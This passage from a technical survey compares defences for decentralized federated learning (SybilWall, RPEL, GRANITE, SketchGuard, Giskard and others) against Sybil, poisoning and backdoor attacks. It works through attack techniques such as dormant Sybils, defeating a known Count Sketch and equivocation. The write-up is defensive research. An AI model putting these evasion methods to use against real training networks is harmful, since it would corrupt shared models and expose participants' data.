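A long history can also hide a recent attack. Most defences assume that the same nodes are malicious throughout training. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) points out that real faults can be intermittent and an attacker may attack for only a limited time.

Suppose two Sybils behave honestly for 100 rounds on different data, one sending (1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 1, 0). Then both switch to the poisoned model (0, 0, 1). After $k$ rounds of the attack, their histories are $(100,0,k)$ and $(0,100,k)$, and their cosine similarity is

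$$\frac{k^2}{100^2+k^2}$$

This is only 0.05 after 24 rounds and 0.5 after 100. After about 128 rounds it passes 0.62, where a Sybil would lose all its weight beside a fully trusted neighbour. The delay would occur even if every record arrived instantly. Real models have much more in common than these, so the numbers are only illustrative. The attack also requires the Sybils to send different models during the quiet period, but this need not take much computing power, since each could send back an average of its neighbours' models.

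*Hopper* describes a similar attack on peer sampling. The protocol in *AUPE* (2026) counts how often each node's identifier has appeared and makes frequent identifiers less likely to be selected. To get around this, attackers behave normally for a long time before flooding the network with their identifiers. Suppose every identifier has appeared 200 times, and the attackers' identifiers then start to appear ten times as often as the rest. By the time an honest identifier's count reaches 210, an attacker's has reached 300. The attacker's count is only about 1.4 times the honest one, even though its identifier is now appearing ten times as often.

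In a simulation of 1,000 nodes, 20% of them malicious, the attack began after 10,000 quiet rounds. Under AUPE, the malicious share of honest nodes' contact lists jumped from 20% to about 68% and stayed above 20% for the remaining 10,000 rounds. Hopper halves all its counts whenever its limited memory fills up, which keeps the ratios roughly intact but gives new observations more influence. Under Hopper, the malicious share settled at about 26% within a few hundred rounds. With 40% malicious nodes, however, it settled at about 70%, so fresher counts did not restore fair sampling.

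SybilWall could borrow this idea by letting old models fade from its histories:

$$h_i^T=\beta h_i^{T-1}+w_i^T$$

Receivers could still recover the latest model by computing $h_i^T-\beta h_i^{T-1}$. With $\beta=0.95$, the two Sybils in the example would exceed a similarity of 0.62 after about 17 rounds of attack instead of 128. But the latest 24 rounds would then carry 71% of the weight in a current history, and a record that is 24 rounds old would include none of them. A shorter memory would reveal changes sooner only if the records also arrived sooner, and it would average out less of the random variation between training batches. Nobody appears to have tested this variant.

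### When to discard a record

SybilWall sets no age limit for records. A limit that is too short would remove distant records before replacements arrive. Suppose the limit is 50 rounds. With the chances from the worked example, a record that comes through one relay has a 12% chance of going more than 50 rounds without a refresh. For a record that needs a second relay, the chance is at least 38%, even before counting the copy's age on arrival. A sensible limit would therefore allow more time for records that have travelled further.

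An age limit would help against a Sybil that floods its neighbour's database with records of invented nodes. If records expire after 50 rounds, an attacker that sends one such record per round over a single link can keep only about 50 in the database, because it has to renew each one before it expires.

The limit works only if nodes also reject records dated in the future. A Sybil could sign a harmless-looking history in round 50 and date it round 1,000. Since SybilWall keeps the record with the later date, the misdated record would block genuine newer records for 950 rounds. Srivastava and Ulukus mention a related attack called timestomping, in which an adversary changes timestamps so that nodes accept older information as new.

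Deleting every old record would also throw away evidence about abandoned Sybils. A node could keep records longer if they once exposed a neighbour, since an attacker who returns with a similar model would match them again.

### Meeting distant nodes directly

If nodes change neighbours often, they can compare distant nodes' current models without waiting for a relay. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) presents Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), in which each node requests the models of $s$ randomly chosen nodes every round and combines them with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. RPEL is meant to resist attackers that may send a different model to every node.

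With 100 nodes and $s=15$, a node has a 15% chance per round of contacting any particular other node, so it receives that node's current model about every seven rounds on average. It could find a matching pair of Sybils even sooner. If ten of the 100 nodes are Sybils, a sample of 15 contains at least two of them about 47% of the time. A similarity test could then compare their models directly, though RPEL doesn't include one.

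RPEL's safety depends on how many attackers a node could draw in an unlucky round. With $b$ attackers among $n$ nodes, the number of attackers in a sample of $s$ nodes follows a hypergeometric distribution, as when drawing cards without replacement. El Mrini and colleagues look for a number $\hat b$ such that no honest node is likely to sample more than $\hat b$ attackers in any round of training. They call $\hat b/(s+1)$ the effective adversarial fraction, which must stay below one half.

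| Dataset | Nodes | Attackers | Models requested per round | Effective adversarial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 10 | 15 | 0.44 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 6 | 15 | 0.375 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 0.43 |

RPEL reached very high accuracy on the digits under all three attacks tested, and close to 75% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, requesting six models worked as well as requesting all 19. RPEL was also more robust than methods on fixed random graphs with the same number of exchanges, especially when each node had few links. These attacks were meant to ruin the model, so the results don't show whether RPEL would stop a backdoor.

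The required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes. In a separate simulation of 100,000 nodes with 10% attackers, each node sampled 30 others, and every sample had an honest majority for 200 rounds. But a binomial approximation gives about a 6% chance that at least one honest node draws a sample with a malicious majority during such a run.

Changing neighbours also weakens security, because a lone attacker that can send its model directly to only a few nodes on a fixed graph would eventually reach every node under RPEL. SybilWall also could not adopt the method unchanged, because its receivers recover a model by taking the difference between two consecutive histories from the same sender. If neighbours changed every round, each message would have to include the model as well.

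### Where Sybils can bias the sample

RPEL assumes that each node can choose uniformly from all participants and contact any of them. In a large open network, no node has a complete list of participants, so nodes have to learn about each other through peer sampling, which brings back some of the delay. According to *PeerSwap* (2024), a node's neighbours in gossip-based samplers remain strongly correlated with its initial neighbours during the first few rounds of exchange.

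Peer sampling gives attackers a new target. *GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) points out that an occasional bad sample of peers matters little when nodes are only passing on a message, because the message can get through later. In learning, one round with too many attackers in the sample can poison a model, and the poison then spreads to other nodes.

In GRANITE, each node remembers every identifier it has received. It has 20 places for neighbours and fills each one with the remembered identifier that a hash function ranks lowest, so an identifier received a thousand times has no advantage over one received once. Nodes regularly change the hash functions to get new neighbours. Unlike AUPE's counts, this memory doesn't become misleading with age as long as the remembered nodes stay in the network.

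Attackers can still gain an early advantage by spreading their identifiers before honest nodes have learned about each other. Belal and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected malicious share of a node's neighbours:

$$B(t)=\frac{B}{B+C(t)},\qquad C(t)=|\mathcal H|-\big(|\mathcal H|-C(0)\big)e^{-\alpha t/|\mathcal H|}$$

$B$ is the number of attackers, $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of honest nodes, $C(t)$ is the number of honest nodes the node knows by round $t$, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which honest identifiers arrive. With 90 attackers and 210 honest nodes, 21 of which the node knows at the start, the bound falls from 81% to 55% after 20 rounds and 34% after 100. The true share falls faster, and in simulations with 300 nodes it came close to the attackers' share of the whole network within about 20 rounds.

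GRANITE uses the bound to decide how many received models to treat as suspicious, and relaxes the filter as the bound falls. With the better of its two main filters, it stayed close to the accuracy of training without an attack when up to 30% of nodes were attackers. Training with an earlier sampler, BASALT, did well with 10% attackers if nodes discarded all but one of the models they received. With 30%, training collapsed, and after 40 rounds 60% of the honest network was no longer reachable from every honest node.

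Belal and colleagues accept the bad start because learning can recover from attacks that only reduce accuracy. That reasoning is less convincing for backdoors, which honest training may barely weaken. A record passed through one SybilWall relay also takes about twenty rounds to arrive on average, so an attacker could do its damage early under either design.

Some networks speed up communication further by giving a few nodes, called hubs, links to everyone. Any two nodes are then at most two links apart, which would greatly shorten the path a record travels. In *LIFT*, Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues (2026) studied Elevator, a protocol in which nodes choose ten hubs by counting which identifiers appear most often in their neighbours' lists. In a network of 1,000 nodes, coordinated attackers who listed only each other began to capture hub positions systematically once they made up 2% of the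 nodes, and they held all ten at 5%.

After 100 cycles, LIFT replaces the hubs with nodes that everyone selects using the same random-number generator. When 5% of nodes were attackers, an average of only 0.34 hubs were malicious afterwards. With 10%, attackers regained about 41% of the remaining hubs by the end, and with 15%, about 63%. The generator's starting value comes from the identities of the old hubs, so attackers who had captured those positions might be able to influence the new selection.

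All these methods limit the attacker's identities in some way. RPEL and GRANITE assume a fixed number of malicious nodes, Hopper assumes a mechanism that prevents Sybils, and LIFT assumes that nodes cannot choose their identifiers. SybilWall's threat model has no such limit. If an attacker added 1,000 Sybils to a network of 210 honest nodes, even a uniform random sample of 20 nodes would contain only three or four honest ones on average. A similarity test might still catch the Sybils in that sample, unless they had disguised their models.

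## What the extra messages cost

SybilWall's records arrive late because each message carries only one. Sending more would shorten the delay, but a record is as large as the model, so even one per message doubles the traffic of ordinary training.

### Traffic with eight neighbours

Suppose a node has eight neighbours, the maximum in the SybilWall experiments. In plain exchange, it sends its model to all eight in every round. Under SybilWall, each message contains the node's own history and one relayed history, each the size of a model. LeNet-5, with about 62,000 parameters, takes up 0.25 MB at 4 bytes per parameter. A model with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

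| Sent per node per round | LeNet-5 | Billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exchange | 2 MB | 16 GB |
| SybilWall | 4 MB | 32 GB |
| ARGUS, at most | 2.7 MB | 16.03 GB |

The node receives about as much as it sends. At an upload speed of 50 megabits per second, sending the billion-parameter model to eight neighbours takes about 43 minutes, and the relay adds another 43.

The figures for ARGUS assume that every node flags every neighbour. Each neighbour has seven other neighbours, so a node answers up to 56 queries per round. A full-colour trigger for a 32 × 32 image takes 12 kB, so 56 of them add 0.7 MB. Witnesses could cut that 0.7 MB to about 17 kB by sending only the 51 pixels that the comparison uses. For the larger model, the table assumes images of 224 × 224 pixels, whose triggers add 34 MB, or 0.2%. Trigger size depends on the image, not the model, so the extra traffic matters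 less as models grow. In the experiments by Biswas and colleagues, the triggers raised total traffic on TinyImageNet only from 135.37 to 135.38 MB per round.

SybilWall's 32 GB is probably too low, because a running sum needs more precision than a single model. In the common 2-byte format, rounding can change a number by up to 0.05%. After 1,000 rounds, a history is about 1,000 times as large as one model, so the rounding error can reach half the value of a parameter. The receiver recovers the model by subtracting one of these histories from another. Using 4 bytes per parameter for histories would fix this but raise the traffic to 64 GB. A sender could instead transmit its new model in 2 bytes, sign the updated history and let each neighbour add the model to its stored copy. This would take 48 GB, with relayed histories still at 4 bytes per parameter.

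### Storage and comparisons

A SybilWall node also stores one history for every node it has heard of. Its similarity test compares every pair of them, including pairs of distant nodes, because pardoning depends on each record's closest match. With $n$ records, that makes $n(n-1)/2$ pairs:

| Stored records | Pairs | Storage, LeNet-5 | Storage, billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 2 MB | 16 GB |
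| 68 | 2,278 | 17 MB | 136 GB |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 248 MB | 2 TB |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 2.5 GB | 20 TB |

The row with 68 records matches the earlier example of a node with eight neighbours and 60 distant records. When Werthenbach and Pouwelse timed the same kind of comparison for FoolsGold on LeNet-5, the time grew with the square of the number of nodes, and the experiment used all its allocated memory. They present this as a weakness of federated learning, but the comparison time grows in the same way for a SybilWall node with a full database.

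A node can avoid most of the computation by saving the similarities from earlier rounds. Only the eight neighbours' histories and at most eight relayed records change each round. With 10,000 records, the node recomputes about 160,000 pairs instead of 50 million, and the work grows in proportion to the number of records. Storage is harder to reduce, because dropping old records discards possible matches.

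ARGUS, by contrast, requires little storage but a lot of computation. With eight neighbours, 1,000 classes and three refinement steps, a node would perform about 24,000 gradient steps per round to look for triggers. Biswas and colleagues point out that the search for each class is independent, so a node could divide the classes among several processors. They also suggest searching more thoroughly early in training, when a backdoor can take hold more easily, and less as the model stabilizes.

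### Screening neighbours with short summaries

A node that rejects a neighbour's model has wasted the download. *SketchGuard* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Azzedin, 2025) reduces this waste by having nodes exchange short summaries first and download full models only from neighbours whose summaries look acceptable. It works with filters that reject models too far from the node's own, and its main tests use one such filter, BALANCE. SketchGuard judges only direct neighbours and relays no evidence about distant nodes, but it shows how much a node can learn from a very small summary.

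The summary is a Count Sketch. A random function $h$ assigns each of the model's $d$ parameters to one of $k$ buckets, and another random function $s$ gives each parameter a sign, +1 or −1. The sketch contains one number per bucket $b$, the signed sum of the parameters in it:

$$CS(w)[b]=\sum_{i:\,h(i)=b}s(i)\,w_i$$

A model with parameters (3, 1, 2, 5) can be sketched using two buckets. If the first and third parameters go into bucket 1 with signs + and −, and the second and fourth go into bucket 2 with sign +, the sketch is (3 − 2, 1 + 5) = (1, 6). With the same buckets and signs, the model (3, 2, 2, 3) has the sketch (1, 5).

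The squared distance between the two models is 1² + 2² = 5, but between the sketches it is 1, because the differences of +1 and −2 partly cancel in bucket 2. If the fourth parameter had been assigned a minus sign, the sketches would have been (1, −4) and (1, −1), with a squared distance of 9. Both signs are equally likely, so the expected squared distance between the sketches is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the same as between the models.

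With more buckets, fewer parameters collide and the estimate varies less. For two models $u$ and $v$ chosen without knowledge of the buckets and signs, the guarantee is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|u-v\|^2\le\|CS(u)-CS(v)\|^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\|u-v\|^2$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a single sketch, $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/(k\varepsilon^2)$. With the 400 buckets used in the experiments, the guarantee still allows an error of more than 15% in about one case in five. Taking the median over several independent sketches makes such errors exponentially rarer.

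The number of buckets needed does not depend on model size. The 400 numbers take up 1.6 kB, while one test model, with 834,000 parameters, takes up 3.3 MB.

### Why the sketch must be unpredictable

An attacker who knows the buckets and signs can hide a change of any size. In the example, adding 1,000 to both the first and the third parameter gives (1003, 1, 1002, 5), whose sketch is still (1, 6). Such changes exist for any sketch with fewer numbers than the model has parameters, and for a Count Sketch, finding them takes little computation.

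In the 2025 version of SketchGuard, all nodes used the same hash functions and accepted a model if its sketch passed the test and matched the full download. The attack above would satisfy both conditions. Rangwala and colleagues revised the design in 2026, and a round now works as follows:

1. After local training, each node sends its neighbours a commitment, which is a hash of its model and a secret random number.
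2. Once the nodes have exchanged commitments, they obtain a new random seed that sets the buckets and signs for the round. The seed can come from a public randomness service or from random numbers that the nodes contribute.
3. Nodes exchange sketches and apply BALANCE's distance rule to them.
4. Each node downloads the full models whose sketches passed. It checks them against the commitments and sketches, then applies BALANCE's rule again to the full models.
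5. The node averages the models that passed every check and permanently bans any neighbour whose model does not match its commitment or sketch.

A node runs the exact test on each full model it downloads, so it never averages a model that BALANCE would have refused. An error in the sketch can still make the node skip an honest neighbour or download a model it then rejects. With an error of 15%, a sketch can misjudge only models close to BALANCE's limit, between 0.86 and 1.16 times the allowed distance. Rangwala and colleagues tested attackers who placed their models in this range, 5% beyond the limit, and the sketch let through 17.6% of these models. Without the exact test, the error rate on handwritten characters was 68.2%, compared with 29.2% for both BALANCE and the complete SketchGuard.

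Making nodes commit before they know the seed preserves the download savings. Attackers who know the seed in advance can make every sketch look harmless and force a full download each time. When 40% of nodes were attackers and the exact test was also missing, this attack raised the error rate to 97.9%. With the exact test, the error rate stayed low, but nodes downloaded as much as under BALANCE.

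An attacker could still send a false sketch, for instance by copying the receiver's own. The ban limits this to one wasted download per malicious link over the whole run. In the experiment, nodes made 159 wasted downloads instead of 5,553 and banned no honest neighbours.

Equivocation remains possible, because an attacker can commit to a different model on each link and use the seed to choose which one to forward to whom. This cannot make a model pass the exact test, but it can waste one download per malicious link in every round. If senders signed their commitments, neighbours could gossip them as evidence, compare them and prove the equivocation. This would add little traffic, because each commitment is only 32 bytes.

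### What screening saves

If a node has $N$ neighbours and accepts $A$ of them, its traffic relative to full exchange is about

$$\frac{s}{m}+\frac{A}{N}$$

where $s$ is the size of a sketch with its commitment and $m$ is the size of a model. The first term is about 0.0005 for the 834,000-parameter model, so the saving comes almost entirely from rejected neighbours. With 30% attackers, traffic fell to 0.70 times that of full exchange. There was no saving without an attack, or against two attacks whose models BALANCE accepted. If at least half the neighbours are honest and pass the filter, screening can save at most half the traffic.

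Sending numbers at lower precision saves more. With 8-bit models, BALANCE used a quarter of its normal traffic even without sketches, and SketchGuard used 17%.

Rangwala and colleagues also timed rounds on 20 nodes with emulated network links. Twelve nodes had slow upload connections of 10 megabits per second, and eight had fast ones. With 30% attackers on a sparse random graph, a round took 28.7 seconds under BALANCE and 17.5 under SketchGuard, or 0.61 times as long. Part of the speedup came from letting nodes download a model from any peer with a copy, which is safe because they can check it against the commitment. With screening alone, a round took 0.74 times as long as under BALANCE. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of three to five seconds. Without an attack, screening alone made rounds 21% slower because nodes had to wait for the commitments and sketches.

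The 2025 version reported up to 82% less computation than existing methods. With the added safeguards, screening and averaging take 3.6 to 5.1 times as much computation as in BALANCE. The extra computation matters little on slow links. For a model with 60 million parameters and 299 neighbours, Rangwala and colleagues estimate that rejecting half the neighbours would cut a round from 191 to 95 minutes, and that computation would make up 1.5% of the time. The extra computation takes longer than the transfer time it saves only on links faster than about 4 to 7 gigabits per second.

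SketchGuard does not make the underlying filter stronger. The experiments used a tolerance $\gamma$ of 2, so at the start of training a neighbour's model could differ from the node's own model by up to twice the latter's length. Attackers who stayed just inside that limit raised BALANCE's error rate to about 90%. Tightening $\gamma$ to 0.5 reduced the error rate to 34%. These tests measured overall errors, so they do not show how many backdoors would pass the filter.

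### Sketches in place of relayed histories

SybilWall needs histories from distant nodes only to measure how similar the histories are, and a sketch can estimate that similarity. No published work appears to have combined SybilWall with sketching, so the following analysis is untested.

As sketches, all 68 records in the earlier example would fit into 109 kB, less than half the size of one LeNet-5 history. For a billion-parameter model, 10,000 sketches would take 16 MB, compared with 2 GB for a single history. A node could then send its neighbours every new record it received, with no random draw. Each record would cross one link per round, so the delay between two nodes would fall from dozens of rounds to the number of links separating them.

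Accuracy should not be a problem. For two unrelated histories, the typical error in cosine similarity is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.05 with 400 buckets. The largest of 1,000 such errors would be around 0.16, well below the similarity of 0.38 at which a node starts to lose weight. For nearly identical histories, the error is much smaller.

A sketch of a sum equals the sum of the sketches, so a node could add up each round's sketch just as SybilWall adds up models. But this works only if the buckets and signs stay the same throughout training, and SketchGuard must change them every round to keep attackers from exploiting them.

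With a fixed sketch, Sybils could disguise themselves by changing their models very slightly. In the four-parameter example, raising the first parameter by 1 and lowering the third by 1 changes the first number in the sketch by 2. In general, an attacker who knows the sketch can choose a change that the sketch magnifies by a factor of $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is about 12 for LeNet-5 and 1,600 for a billion-parameter model. If two identical Sybils with a billion parameters each changed their model by 0.2% of its length, in different directions, the similarity of their sketches could fall from 1 to about 0.1. Such small changes would probably have little effect on the backdoor.

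One solution is to avoid adding sketches. Each node already has its full history, so it could commit to that history every round and then sketch all of it with the new seed. Receivers would have to compare records from the same round, because sketches with different seeds can't be compared. They could do this by keeping their neighbours' old sketches, which would take up only 1.3 MB for eight neighbours and 100 rounds. This would also remove the age mismatch between relayed and current histories. However, the whole network would have to agree on each seed, while SketchGuard only requires neighbours to agree.

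A distant receiver also never downloads the full model, so it cannot apply the exact test that SketchGuard's safety depends on. It has to rely on the source's direct neighbours, who have the model and can check the sketch, but an accomplice among them would relay a false one. For example, a Sybil could copy an honest node's sketch, sign it as its own and have another Sybil relay it. Receivers would see two identical nodes and might exclude the honest one. The same trick works with SybilWall's full histories, but sketches make it easy to repeat for hundreds of nodes. Receivers could prevent this by requiring proof that the Sybil had committed to its history before the honest node published its sketch. Commitments would then have to reach distant nodes before anyone revealed a sketch, which would bring back some of the delay.

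### What relayed histories reveal

In plain exchange, a node sends its model only to its direct neighbours. SybilWall's relay also lets distant nodes recover the model, because anyone who receives a node's histories from two consecutive rounds can subtract one from the other, just as its neighbours do. Histories from rounds further apart give the average model over the rounds in between, which is close to the current model once training has settled.

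A distant node that also collected the histories of the source's neighbours could estimate the average the source started training from, and therefore what the source learned from its own data. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds of privacy attack that use such updates. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data, and inversion attacks reconstruct the training examples.

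Decentralized learning leaks data to distant nodes even without a relay. The attacks in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) reconstruct private data from nodes that are not the attacker's neighbours. The three-node line shows how this can happen when nodes only average. A, B and C start with 3, 6 and 12. B sends C its starting value, 6, and then 7 after the first round of averaging. Since 7 is the mean of all three starting values, C knows they sum to 21 and can subtract 6 and its own 12 to find that A held 3. Training between rounds of averaging makes the calculation harder, but the paper shows that reconstruction is still possible under reasonable assumptions, even if all nodes fully trust their direct neighbours.

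The relay makes this easier because the attacker no longer has to recover individual models from averages. How much privacy nodes lose depends on who their neighbours are. In SybilWall's threat model, an attacker can link a Sybil to any honest node and receive its model directly, so the relay reveals little more to that attacker. Hospitals that share models only with trusted partners would lose more privacy.

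Nodes could add random noise to their models before sending them, but the noise averages out in a running sum. After 100 rounds, the average model has only a tenth as much noise as a single model. Sketches would reveal less per message, but with a new seed every round, an observer would collect 400 new numbers about a node's history each time. After 155 rounds, it would have as many numbers as LeNet-5 has parameters.

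ARGUS reveals less because witnesses send triggers instead of models. A trigger still depends on the witness's private validation images (at most one per class), so it could contain traces of them. The ARGUS experiments did not measure this.

### Computing a median without seeing any model

Touat and colleagues designed Giskard to resist poisoning without exposing any individual model. It replaces neighbourhood averaging with a median over the entire network, calculated separately for each parameter.

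The nodes find the median by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie. Suppose five nodes hold 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and the range runs from 0 to 16. The nodes first count how many values are at most 8. Four are, which is a majority, so the median is at most 8. Only two values are at most 4, so the median is above 4. Three are at most 6, and three are at most 5, so the median is above 4 and at most 5.

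Each node answers with a 1 or a 0, which it splits into secret shares for a small committee. A minority of the members cannot reconstruct the answer from their shares, but the committee can add up the answers and check that each one is a 0 or a 1. A malicious node can therefore change a count by at most one, however extreme its model is. A tree of committees combines the counts, and the committee at the top adds random noise before revealing the total.

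The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much the result can depend on any one node's data. Roughly, including a node's data can make any outcome at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely as it would be without that data, where $\varepsilon$ is a parameter that sets the limit. Adding noise to the counts disturbs the result less than having every node add noise to its own model, which would make honest models vary more and poisoned ones harder to filter out.

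Touat and colleagues calculated the traffic for the busiest node when a network computes the median of one number per node in ten steps. With 10% attackers, the traffic was 392 GB in a network of 1,000 nodes and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. With 1% attackers and a million nodes, it was still 722 times less than in a design where one committee processes every input. But traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so at the 1,000-node rate of 392 GB per parameter, one round for LeNet-5 would take about 24 million GB, compared with 4 MB for SybilWall.

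Touat and colleagues tested accuracy by simulating the calculation without encryption. In 11 of 12 settings with 11,850 nodes, 24% of them attackers, Giskard was more accurate than two methods that add noise to each model. Its accuracy on handwritten characters stayed near 91% under an attack that reverses updates. But the privacy guarantee was weak. At $\varepsilon=10$, a node's data could make an outcome 22,000 times as likely, and some tests used $\varepsilon=100$.

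The median also performed poorly on non-IID data. In tests on CIFAR-10 without privacy noise, 25 of the 100 nodes were attackers who knew all the honest updates. Under one of the two attacks tested, accuracy was 57% when nodes had similar data but only 17% at a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5. A more robust method reached 70% and 44%, but its calculations are too demanding to run on secret shares.

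Giskard also assumes that fewer than a quarter of the nodes are malicious and that each node has a verified key, so it does not solve the problem of unlimited Sybils. Because nobody sees individual models, nodes cannot compare histories or recover triggers to identify attackers. An attacker can therefore stay in the network and send poisoned updates every round, and the median has to limit the damage each time.
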